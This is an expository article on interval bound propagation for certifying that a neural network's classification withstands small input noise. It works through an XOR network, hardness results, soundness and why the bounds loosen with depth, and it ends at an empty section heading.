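# Interval analysis as a measure of how robust a neural network's classification is to small input noise

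## What it means for a classification to withstand small input noise

Interval analysis can prove that a neural network gives an input the same label after small changes to its values. It replaces each input value with a range, computes the range of outputs these allow, and checks whether a different label could score highest within that range. The largest amount of noise that passes this check is a measure of robustness.

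### A classifier, its scores and its margin

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns one label, or class, from a fixed set. A feed-forward neural network does this in a sequence of stages called layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. Units in the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, then apply a simple nonlinear function to the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network labels a set of example inputs well. They stay fixed after training, so the network is then an ordinary mathematical function.

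The output layer has one unit for each class, and each unit produces that class's score, or logit. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes logits as raw predictions, before any conversion to probabilities. The network assigns the input to the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It is positive when the classification is correct and zero at a tie.

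A network small enough to check on paper computes "exclusive or" (XOR): given two inputs, each 0 or 1, it tells whether they differ. One hidden layer with two ReLU units is enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score of "different" = h₁ − 2h₂

score of "same" = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | "different" | "same" | Class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | same | 1 |
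| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | different | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | different | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | same | 1 |

All four answers are right, each with a margin of 1.

### Noise, the perturbation box and the true robust radius

These formulas also work for inputs other than 0 and 1. If the two bits arrive as voltages and a sensor reads (0.1, 0.95), the network still returns scores of 0.95 for "different" and 0.05 for "same". For a network trained only on zeros and ones, real-valued noise means small deviations from those values. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) also assumes real-valued inputs for networks in general, with rational weights and arbitrary real vectors as inputs. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, noise smaller than 1 is impossible, and testing all four inputs is enough to check the network.

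A network's scores on the training examples do little to determine its scores at the points in between. For example, we can replace h₁ with max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 9) and make the score of "different" this new h₁ minus 11h₂, with the score of "same" still equal to 1 minus that score. The altered network has exactly the same scores as the original on all four 0/1 inputs. Yet its two scores tie at (−0.025, 0.975), which differs from (0, 1) by only 0.025 in each coordinate, and a slightly larger shift in the same direction gives the wrong class. The original network has a margin of 0.9 at that point. A large margin at an input is therefore no evidence that the classification is robust around it.

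To cover all noise up to a given size ε, one considers every input in which each coordinate differs from the original by at most ε. This set is called the perturbation box, or ℓ∞ ball. Each coordinate may move independently, and all of them may move by the full ε together. The classification is robust to this noise if the smallest margin anywhere in the box is positive. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) express this as minimising the difference between the correct class's score and each other score over the box, then checking the sign of the result.

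For the XOR network, the minimum margin is easy to find because both scores depend only on the sum t = x₁ + x₂. Around the input (0, 1), the score of "different" is 1 − |t − 1|, so the margin is 1 − 2|t − 1|. Noise of up to ε in each coordinate can move t away from 1 by as much as 2ε, so the smallest margin in the box is 1 − 4ε, which is positive when ε is below 0.25. When ε is 0.25, the scores tie at some points in the box, such as (0.25, 1.25), and larger noise can change the class.

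The true robust radius is the largest ε for which no input in the box changes the class. For (0, 1) it is 0.25, if the tie at that value counts as the limit. The other three 0/1 inputs have the same radius, because the class flips where the sum t crosses 0.5 or 1.5, and their sums are also exactly 0.5 from the nearest crossing. A radius is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs are allowed. The 0.25 figure assumes the full box. If inputs must stay between 0 and 1, t can move by only ε within the box around (0, 1), and the radius there doubles to 0.5.

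Interest in this radius grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that a person cannot tell from a correctly classified one but that the network puts in a different class. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, credit the discovery to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. By 2018 researchers had also found such inputs for object detection, speech recognition, malware detection and reading comprehension, in some cases without access to the network's weights. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still describe deep networks as vulnerable. Whether a change is imperceptible depends on human eyesight, and the box with a small ε is the usual mathematical substitute for that judgement.

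### Why the exact radius is hard to compute

The box contains infinitely many points, so testing a finite sample of them can miss a region where the label changes. For the XOR network at (0, 0) with ε = 1, the four corners of the box have sums of 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the network labels all of them "same" with a full margin of 1, just like the centre. But it labels (0.5, 0.5), halfway to a corner, "different". In higher dimensions, there are too many corners to test. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so its box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶.

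The same objection applies to large test campaigns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient because a finite set of encounters cannot show that a function on a continuous space is correct at every point.

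An exact calculation avoids sampling, but the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Each unit is either on (it passes its sum along) or off (it outputs zero). Fixing the state of every unit makes the network linear, so linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, can determine whether the corresponding piece of the box contains a class change. The XOR network has two units and so at most four patterns of on and off states, while a network with 300 units, the size of each ACAS Xu network, has up to 2³⁰⁰. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound.

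Could a cleverer method avoid the patterns altogether? Probably not in general. Katz and colleagues argue this by turning a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations by "or", and the puzzle is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Nobody has a method that solves all such formulas in time polynomial in their length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would supply one for 3-SAT and for every other problem in the large class NP. In the construction, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and a ReLU unit helps to compute each clause as

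1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three entries is 1, and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses it reaches n only at an assignment that satisfies the whole formula, so anyone who can decide whether the output reaches n has solved the puzzle.

This encoding works for 0/1 inputs, but the original proof made an error in extending it to real-valued ones. If every variable is one half, each clause has a sum of 1.5 and counts as true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues meant to exclude such inputs by adding a gate, max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c) for a small constant c, and requiring the gate's value to lie between 0 and c. At x = 0.5 the gate's value is 0, so the input is still allowed. Requiring a value of exactly c would allow only x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange identified flaws in the proof, noted that a later version by Katz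 and colleagues had fixed the encoding, and gave their own repair. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

These theorems allow fairly general conditions on inputs and outputs, but the plain robustness question is no easier. Wurm proves that deciding whether every input in a box around a given point has the same class is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Co-NP is the counterpart of NP for questions of the form "is there no counterexample?", and a fast method for either would give a fast method for the other. Wurm's chain of reductions passes through a box of infinite radius, which his definition permits. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) avoid the infinite box in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They prove that checking whether a single output stays below a threshold is co-NP-hard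 with one hidden layer, for any set of inputs that contains an open set. This includes every box with ε above zero, and the result applies to robustness because with two classes the margin is a single output of this kind.

Even an approximate answer may be hard to compute. Weng and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of units. Their theorem covers noise with a limit on its total size across all coordinates (the ℓ1 norm), so it does not automatically apply to the box. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification with a fixed output tolerance remains NP-hard for ReLU networks only four units wide.

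All of this concerns the worst case. A particular network may be easy to check, as the XOR network is, and Katz and colleagues found that their algorithm often did not need to split most ReLU units.

### Proved stable, broken or undecided

In practice, one usually bounds the true robust radius from below and above. A proof that no input in the box changes the class gives a lower bound, and the largest ε for which a given method finds such a proof is that method's certified radius. An attack, meaning a search for an input in the box with a different class, gives an upper bound when it succeeds. For any chosen ε, the classification is proved stable, shown to be unstable, or left undecided if neither the proof nor the attack succeeds.

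Suppose some method proves the XOR network stable at (0, 1) up to ε = 0.08, and someone finds that (0.3, 1.3) gets the label "same". The true radius must then lie between 0.08 and 0.3. This evidence does not decide whether the network is stable for an ε of 0.2 or 0.27, although it is in fact stable at 0.2 and unstable at 0.27. A failed proof therefore does not show that the network is fragile, nor does a failed attack show that it is robust, however long the search went on.

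A verification method is sound if it never declares an unstable decision stable, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case correctly. Trying a million random points and then declaring the box safe is unsound. A program that always answers "undecided" is sound but useless, so a sound method should also be judged by how many of the truly stable cases it proves. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a complete verifier may need exponential time, while an incomplete one solves a simplified problem in polynomial time and leaves some cases open.

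Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, is complete in theory, so it always reaches an answer if given enough time. At one of five test inputs to an ACAS Xu network, it found a class change within ε = 0.05 in 24 seconds and took 609 seconds to prove that none exists within 0.025, so the true radius lies between those values. At another input, the proof for ε = 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. In the same study, Reluplex ran out of time on one of the wider safety properties, that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, which left the property undecided. Faster methods certify a smaller radius than the true one. On small networks, the certified bounds of Weng and colleagues were two to three times smaller than the exact values, but computing them was more than 10,000 times faster. Despite years of progress since, Kaulen and colleagues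 report that hard cases often remain infeasible for complete verifiers within a reasonable amount of computation.

Interval analysis tries to prove that a classification is robust. It carries the whole box of noisy inputs through the network by interval arithmetic. The resulting range always contains every value the network can take on that box, which is why Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, call it a sound over-approximation. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, but the method is incomplete, so when its check fails, the classification may or may not be robust.

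## How interval bounds are carried from the input to the class scores

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The range [a, b] contains every number from a to b inclusive, and adding two ranges gives the range of all possible sums of one number from each. Numerical analysts developed the method to track errors in computer calculations, and Ramon Moore did much of the early work at Lockheed in the late 1950s. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, describes its purpose as automatically producing guaranteed upper and lower bounds on exact solutions. A noisy input to a neural network poses a similar problem, since each input value is known only to within ε.

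### The rules for ranges

The rules follow from elementary facts about inequalities. Suppose that x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d]. Then:

x + y lies in [a + c, b + d]

x − y lies in [a − d, b − c]

wx lies in [wa, wb] for a fixed number w ≥ 0, and in [wb, wa] for w < 0

xy lies in [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

g(x) lies in [g(a), g(b)] for any increasing function g

The smallest difference comes from the smallest x and the largest y, so the second rule subtracts the upper end of y's range from the lower end of x's to get the lower bound. Multiplying a range by a negative number also swaps its ends, so −2 times [0, 0.2] is [−0.4, 0]. When two ranges are multiplied, the signs may be mixed, so the bounds are the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. For [−1, 2] and [−1, 3], those products are 1, −3, −2 and 6, so the result lies in [−3, 6].

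One of Moore's examples shows how quickly ranges can grow. Each number in a sequence is 1 minus n times the number before it, and the starting value lies in [0.63, 0.64]. The first step gives [0.36, 0.37], the second [0.26, 0.28] and the third [0.16, 0.22]. By the seventh step the range is [−39.6, 10.8], although the true value is about 0.112. The width has grown from 0.01 to 50.4, a factor of 1 × 2 × … × 7 = 5,040. The final range is exact, because each number in it results from some starting value between 0.63 and 0.64. Each step has the same form as a network unit with one input, a weight of −n and a bias of 1, so large weights widen ranges in a network in the same way.

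### One layer at a time

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, applies these rules to a network layer by layer. It starts with the perturbation box, in which input coordinate i has the range [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε]. Gowal and colleagues define the lower bound of each later unit as the smallest value it can take when every unit in the previous layer may lie anywhere in its own range, independently of the others, and the upper bound as the largest such value. For the layers of a standard network, a short formula gives both bounds.

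An affine layer computes weighted sums and adds biases. If W is the table (matrix) of its weights, with one row for each unit, and b is its list of biases, the layer turns the numbers z into Wz + b. To carry ranges through it, one describes each incoming range by its centre μ, halfway between the ends, and its radius r, half the distance between them. The centres and radii of the outgoing ranges are

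new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the same matrix with every minus sign removed. The bounds are then the new centre minus the new radius and the new centre plus the new radius.

The centre goes through the layer as an ordinary input would. The radius formula covers the worst combination of deviations from the centre. If input j can move by up to rⱼ in either direction, it can change the sum by up to |wⱼ|rⱼ, and in the worst case these changes all have the same sign and add up. The bias shifts the whole range without changing the radius.

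For example, a unit might have weights 3 and −2, a bias of 1, and inputs in the ranges [0, 1] and [1, 2]. The input ranges have centres 0.5 and 1.5, so the new centre is 3(0.5) − 2(1.5) + 1 = −0.5. Both radii are 0.5, so the new radius is 3(0.5) + 2(0.5) = 2.5, and the unit's sum lies in [−3, 2]. The sum can reach both ends, since the inputs 0 and 2 give −3 and the inputs 1 and 1 give 2. The bounds are exact for any weighted sum, because it uses each of its inputs only once. Kearfott (2016), in *Interval Arithmetic*, cites a theorem that interval arithmetic gives the exact range of any expression in which each variable occurs only once.

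An equivalent form works with the ends of the ranges directly. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, splits W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which does the same for the negative weights. With l for the lower and u for the upper ends of the incoming ranges, the new ends are

new lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

new upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

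For the lower bound, each positive weight therefore takes the low end of its input and each negative weight the high end. In the example, this gives 3 × 0 − 2 × 2 + 1 = −3, as before. The two forms agree because W = W⁺ + W⁻ and |W| = W⁺ − W⁻, so that

Wμ − |W|r = W⁺(μ − r) + W⁻(μ + r) = W⁺l + W⁻u,

and the same steps with a plus sign give the upper bound.

The activation function follows the affine layer. ReLU never decreases, so it maps the range [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A range entirely above zero stays unchanged, and one entirely below zero becomes the single value 0. If the range contains zero, the unit may be on or off within the box and is called unstable. For example, a unit with the range [−3, 2] has an output in [0, 2]. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, two older activation functions, are also increasing, so their output bounds are their values at l and u.

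Some newer activation functions do not increase everywhere, so evaluating them only at the ends of an interval can give wrong bounds. GELU, which many language models use, falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near −0.75 before it rises. Its value is about −0.05 at −2 and 0 at 0, so a range built from the two ends of [−2, 0] would leave out values that the unit can take. The general rule of Gowal and colleagues still applies, but to find the true minimum one also has to check the turning point whenever it lies inside the interval.

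An ordinary run of the network, or forward pass, needs one matrix multiplication for each affine layer. IBP needs two in the centre-and-radius form and four in the form with positive and negative weights, so Gowal and colleagues use centres and radii for affine layers. They switch to the ends of the intervals for activations, which adds little work, so IBP takes only about as much computation as two forward passes. The tutorial notebook *Certification of Robustness using Intervals* bounds a digit classifier in which one layer has 1,024 inputs, 512 outputs and therefore 524,288 weights. IBP does about a million multiplications in that layer instead of half a million. The amount of work does not depend on ε or on how many units are unstable. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues could therefore use the method on a network with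 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters.

### Convolution, pooling, normalisation and attention

A convolutional layer, the usual first stage of an image classifier, computes the same small weighted sum at every position in the image. It is an affine layer whose matrix repeats a few weights many times, so the formulas above apply without change. One runs the convolution on the centres, then on the radii with the absolute values of the weights and no bias.

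Max pooling returns the largest of several neighbouring values. Raising any of those values never lowers the result, so the result's lower bound is the largest of the inputs' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the largest of their upper bounds. For the ranges [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.9], the maximum lies in [0.2, 0.9]. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so the rule for weighted sums applies.

In a trained network, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean m from each unit's value, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned shift β. These four numbers are constants, so the step is affine. It maps an interval with centre μ and radius r to one with centre γ(μ − m)/s + β and radius |γ|r/s. During training, m and s are computed from the current batch and change with the inputs, so this rule does not always hold.

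Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, is harder to bound because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For each element of the input, such as a word, affine layers produce two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The network measures how relevant one element is to another by multiplying each entry of one element's query by the matching entry of the other's key and adding the products. The formula |W|r applies only when the weights are fixed, but here noise can change both factors. Interval analysis must therefore use the product rule for each pair of entries and then add the resulting ranges.

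Centres and radii also lose their advantage here because, as Kearfott notes, multiplying in that form yields a range that contains the true one but may be wider. If the factors have centres μ₁ and μ₂ and radii r₁ and r₂, their product differs from μ₁μ₂ by at most |μ₁|r₂ + |μ₂|r₁ + r₁r₂. For [−1, 2] and [−1, 3], the resulting centre is 0.5 and the radius is 5.5, which gives [−5, 6], while the four-product rule gives [−3, 6].

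Attention then passes its relevance scores through the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The resulting weight of an element rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise. Its lower bound is therefore computed from the lower bound of its own score and the upper bounds of the others, and its upper bound from the reverse. The network then multiplies these weights by a third set of input-dependent numbers, so the product rule applies again.

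### The decision rule

At the output, IBP gives a range for the score of every class. It proves the classification stable if the lower bound of the correct class's score is greater than the upper bound of every other score. For example, if the correct class has a score in [2.0, 3.1] and the other two classes have scores in [0.4, 1.8] and [−1.0, 1.2], no noise in the box can change the classification. If the first of those two ranges were [0.4, 2.3] instead, it would overlap the correct class's range, and the result would be undecided. When ε is zero, every range shrinks to a point and the rule becomes the ordinary test of whether the classification is correct.

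Gowal and colleagues describe the same test using a worst-case list of scores, in which the correct class has its lower bound and every other class has its upper bound. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) subtract the upper bound of every other class from the correct class's lower bound, which gives a lower bound on each score difference. The smallest of these lower bounds is a lower bound on the margin throughout the box, so if it is positive, the correct class is certain to score highest.

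This rule can be too pessimistic, because the correct class's lowest score and a rival's highest score might not occur for the same input. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single unit h with the range [0, 1], the correct class has the score 5h + 1, and its only rival has the score 4h. The scores have the ranges [1, 6] and [0, 4], which overlap, so the rule is inconclusive. But the correct class always scores higher, because the difference between the scores is h + 1, which is at least 1.

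Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by subtracting the scores before they compute any bounds for the last layer. Let w and b be the weights and bias of the correct class, and v and c those of a rival. Both scores are affine in the last hidden layer, so their difference is too, with weights w − v and bias b − c. If the hidden units have centres μ and radii r, the difference is at least

(w − v)·μ + b − c − |w − v|·r,

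where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Bounding the two scores separately subtracts (|w| + |v|)·r instead. Since |w − v| is never larger than |w| + |v| for any pair of weights, folding the subtraction into the last layer never makes the bound worse. It helps wherever a hidden unit of uncertain value has weights of the same sign for both classes, as in the example, where the weights 5 and 4 partly cancel. The extra cost is small: a classifier with ten classes needs nine rows of weight differences in place of ten rows of weights.

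### Why the certificate is sound

IBP never certifies an unstable decision as stable, because for every input in the perturbation box, each unit's value lies in the range computed for it. Induction over the layers proves that these ranges hold.

1. The claim is true of the input layer, because the box consists of exactly those inputs whose coordinates lie in the starting ranges.
2. Suppose it is true of one layer, and take any input in the box. The values it produces in that layer all lie in their ranges. The bounds of a unit in the next layer hold for every combination of values from those ranges, and the actual values are one such combination. The unit's own value therefore lies between its bounds, and the claim is true of the next layer.
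3. It follows that every score lies in its range. If the lower bound of the correct class's score exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, then for every input in the box the correct score is at least its lower bound, which exceeds every rival's upper bound, which is at least that rival's score. The correct class wins everywhere in the box.

The same proof works for the version with the folded last layer, with the score differences as the final units. Moore states the underlying property for arithmetic in general: the resulting ranges contain the exact result for any numbers chosen from the starting ranges.

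The proof holds regardless of how the network was trained. The certificate remains valid even if a step returns a wider range than necessary, as the centre-and-radius product does. A narrower range from another sound method can also replace the IBP range of any unit. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round their results.

A score's range may include scores that the network cannot reach, because step 2 allows every combination of values from the incoming ranges, including combinations that no input produces.

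### The XOR network, step by step

The XOR network's score for "different" is f = h₁ − 2h₂, and its score for "same" is 1 − f, so it answers "different" when f exceeds 0.5. The calculations below are for ε < 1/2.

At (0, 0), both inputs lie in [−ε, ε], and the correct answer is "same".

x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2ε, 2ε]

x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies in [−1 − 2ε, −1 + 2ε]

h₁ lies in [0, 2ε]

h₂ is 0, because its sum is negative throughout the box

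f lies in [0, 2ε]

the score of "same" lies in [1 − 2ε, 1]

The rule requires 1 − 2ε to be greater than 2ε, so IBP certifies the classification for every ε below 1/4, which is the true robust radius. With h₂ switched off, the network's score reduces to a single ReLU of x₁ + x₂. Each input occurs only once in this expression, so interval arithmetic gives exact bounds.

At (1, 0), the correct answer is "different". The inputs have centres 1 and 0, each with radius ε. The two hidden sums also have centres 1 and 0, but each has radius ε + ε = 2ε.

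x₁ + x₂ lies in [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε]

x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies in [−2ε, 2ε]

h₁ lies in [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε], with centre 1 and radius 2ε

h₂ lies in [0, 2ε], with centre ε and radius ε

For f, the weights are 1 and −2. The new centre is 1 − 2ε, and the new radius is 1 × 2ε + 2 × ε = 4ε, so

f lies in [1 − 6ε, 1 + 2ε]

the score of "same" lies in [−2ε, 6ε]

The rule now requires 1 − 6ε to be greater than 6ε, which holds only for ε below 1/12. Folding the last layer gives the same limit, because the weights for the two classes have opposite signs at both hidden units and nothing cancels when the scores are subtracted. The difference between the scores is 2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1, and its lower bound, 2(1 − 2ε) − 4 × 2ε − 1 = 1 − 12ε, is positive only for ε below 1/12. The input (0, 1) gives the same results because the network is symmetric in its two inputs.

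At (1, 1), the correct answer is "same" again.

x₁ + x₂ lies in [2 − 2ε, 2 + 2ε], and so does h₁

x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies in [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε], and so does h₂

f is at least 2 − 2ε − 2(1 + 2ε) = −6ε

f is at most 2 + 2ε − 2(1 − 2ε) = 6ε

the score of "same" lies in [1 − 6ε, 1 + 6ε]

The requirement is again 1 − 6ε > 6ε, so the certified radius is 1/12. The next table compares these results with the true ranges.

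| Input | IBP range of f | True range of f | Certified radius | True robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | [0, 2ε] | [0, 2ε] | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | [1 − 6ε, 1 + 2ε] | [1 − 2ε, 1] | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| (1, 1) | [−6ε, 6ε] | [−2ε, 2ε] | 1/12 | 1/4 |

With ε = 0.08 at (1, 0), the score of "different" is at least 0.52 and that of "same" is at most 0.48, so the classification is proved stable. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound for "different" drops to 0.4 and the upper bound for "same" rises to 0.6, so the proof fails, although the actual score of "different" never falls below 0.8. At three of the four inputs, IBP proves stability only up to a third of the true radius, because it lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently even though both depend on the same sum.

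The starting ranges need not be symmetric. The notebook *Certification of Robustness using Intervals* cuts off each pixel's range at 0 and 1, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. It also tests a brightening attack in which pixels within 0.005 of full brightness may rise to 1 and the others stay fixed. If the XOR inputs must also stay between 0 and 1, the ranges at (1, 0) are [1 − ε, 1] and [0, ε]. Both hidden sums then have a radius of ε instead of 2ε, the certified radius doubles to 1/6, and the true radius doubles to 1/2. At (1, 1) the cut-off raises the certified radius from 1/12 to 1/8, while the true radius stays at 1/4. At (0, 0) neither radius changes.

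IBP also distinguishes this network from its fragile variant, in which h₁ is max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 9) and the score of "different" is h₁ − 11h₂. At (0, 1) with the full box, the sum inside h₁ has a radius of 20ε, so h₁ is at least 1 − 20ε. Since h₂ is at most 2ε, the score of "different" is at least 1 − 20ε − 22ε = 1 − 42ε. Certification requires this lower bound to exceed 0.5, so the certified radius is 1/84, or about 0.012, while the true radius is 0.025. At the same input, the original network's certified radius is seven times as large, and its true radius is ten times as large.

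The ranking is correct here, but the certified radius is a third of the true radius in the original network and nearly half in the fragile one. Such a difference could reverse the order if the true radii were closer. For example, if IBP could certify nearly half the true radius of a network where that radius is 0.2, the network would have a larger certified radius than the original XOR network, whose true radius is 0.25.

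## Why the computed bounds are wider than the true range

Interval arithmetic can return too wide a range when a variable occurs more than once in an expression. The standard example is x − x for x in [0, 1]. Its value is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. To reach the upper end, the first x would have to be 1 while the second was 0. This widening is called the dependency problem, and it happens because interval arithmetic treats linked quantities as if they varied independently.

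Two ways of writing the same formula can therefore have different bounds. For ordinary numbers, x(y + z) equals xy + xz. With x in [0, 1], y = 1 and z = −1, interval arithmetic gives 0 for the first form and [−1, 1] for the second, where x appears twice. The usual remedy is to rewrite the formula so that each variable appears as few times as possible, but de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder found this impossible for the networks they studied in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (2009). In a fully connected network with 100 units in its first hidden layer, each input value enters 100 different sums, and the later layers combine those sums again.

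### Two sources of slack in the XOR network

The XOR network has two hidden sums, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = a − 1. At (1, 1), both stay positive throughout the box for every ε below 1/2. Neither unit is unstable, so the ReLUs change nothing and the score of "different" is

f = a − 2b = a − 2(a − 1) = 2 − a.

If a rises by 2ε, the first hidden unit raises f by 2ε and the second lowers it by 4ε, a net change of −2ε. IBP instead adds the sizes of the two effects, which gives a radius of 6ε. In this example, f simplifies to 2 − x₁ − x₂, where each input occurs only once, so interval arithmetic on this form gives the exact range.

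At (1, 0), the second hidden unit is unstable. It is off when a is below 1, giving f = a, and on when a is above 1, giving f = 2 − a. No single affine formula describes f over the whole box, so the algebra used at (1, 1) does not apply.

The range [0, 2ε] that IBP computes for the unstable unit is exact. The bounds become wider than the true range when the next layer combines this unit with the other one. Instability makes this extra width harder to remove, because the relation between the two units is no longer linear.

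Slack can also make units look unstable when they are not. With ε = 0.1 at (1, 0), IBP gives f the range [0.4, 1.2], while the true range is [0.8, 1]. If a further layer had a ReLU unit with input f − 0.5, IBP would give that input the range [−0.1, 0.7] and treat the unit as unstable. The input's true range is [0.3, 0.5], so the unit would always be on.

### How boxes add false points

The same loss can be seen geometrically. As the inputs vary over the box around (1, 1), the pair (h₁, h₂) moves along a line segment from (2 − 2ε, 1 − 2ε) to (2 + 2ε, 1 + 2ε). IBP stores separate ranges for h₁ and h₂, which together form a square with this segment as its diagonal. No input produces any other point in the square. The lower bound of −6ε comes from the corner (2 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε), which is as far from the segment as any point in the square.

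*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this in a small network. Over the input box [−1, 1]², the rival class's score minus the correct class's score is never above −0.3, so the classification is robust. IBP cannot prove this because its upper bound is 0.6, which is above zero. The bound is too loose because IBP draws a new box after every layer. The smallest box around the scores the network can actually reach would have been enough for a proof.

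IBP also carries each layer's false points into the next layer along with the real ones, so the error compounds. Suppose a layer computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with biases that keep every ReLU on. A second layer with the same weights returns the original x₁ and x₂, apart from a shift due to the biases, so the true range is no wider after the pair than before it. But IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at each layer, which doubles the computed range with every pair. After 20 layers, the computed range is 1,024 times too wide.

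For networks without activation functions, Mao and colleagues give the error in closed form. If W₁, …, W_L are the weight matrices, then the radii of the outputs are

true radius = |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a list with the same entry for every input. The true calculation multiplies the matrices first and removes the minus signs afterwards, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP removes the minus signs first. The ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius is the tightness, which is 1 when IBP is exact and near 0 when it is very loose. For the XOR network at (1, 1) it is 1/3.

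With two layers, IBP is exact for every box only if the products of weights along different paths from the same input to the same output never have opposite signs. The XOR network fails this condition because the path from x₁ through h₁ has the product 1 and the path through h₂ has −2. Networks with no negative weights satisfy it, but they can represent far fewer functions. The condition also restricts other networks. If the combined matrix is d × d and no weight is zero, one can choose only 2d − 1 of its d² signs freely, which is 199 out of 10,000 for d = 100.

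### Growth with width and depth

How fast do the ranges grow in a network that nobody has trained yet? Suppose a layer has n inputs, each with radius r, and draws its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for ReLU networks. IBP multiplies r by the sum of the absolute weights. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), so the expected new radius is

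n × √(2/n) × √(2/π) × r = 2√(n/π) × r.

For n = 100, the factor is about 11.3.

ReLU then halves the radius, on average. It turns a range [−r, r] into [0, r], which has half the radius. Ranges well above zero keep their full radius and ranges well below zero shrink to a point, so these cases also average one half if the centres lie symmetrically around zero. An affine layer followed by ReLU therefore multiplies the typical radius by about √(n/π), or 5.6 for n = 100. After five such layers, the factor is about 5,700, and noise of 0.001 has grown to a radius of 5.7. The ordinary activations stay roughly the same size from layer to layer, because the variance 2/n is chosen to keep them stable.

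Part of this growth is real, since a random network does amplify some changes to its input. The tightness measures only the overestimate. In a two-layer network without activation functions, the true effect of one input on one output is a sum of n products with random signs, where n is now the number of hidden units. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum grows only like √n. IBP adds the absolute values of these products, so its sum grows like n. Mao and colleagues derive the exact ratio of the expected true radius to the expected IBP radius, which is close to √(π/(2n)) for large n. It is about 0.13 for 100 hidden units and 0.056 for 500. With ReLU, the ratio is larger by a factor that approaches √2, which is consistent with about half of the units being off and the effective width being smaller.

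Depth loosens the bounds more than width does. With L layers, the tightness is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). For ten layers and a width of 500, this maximum is 0.056⁵, or less than one millionth.

Smaller starting weights do not make the IBP bounds tighter relative to the true range. With a variance of 2π/n² instead of 2/n, the typical IBP radius stays constant from layer to layer, but for n = 100 the activations then shrink by a factor of 5.6 per layer. Lowering the variance reduces the true radii and the IBP radii by the same factor, so the ratio between them is the same for any variance.

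### Measurements in trained networks

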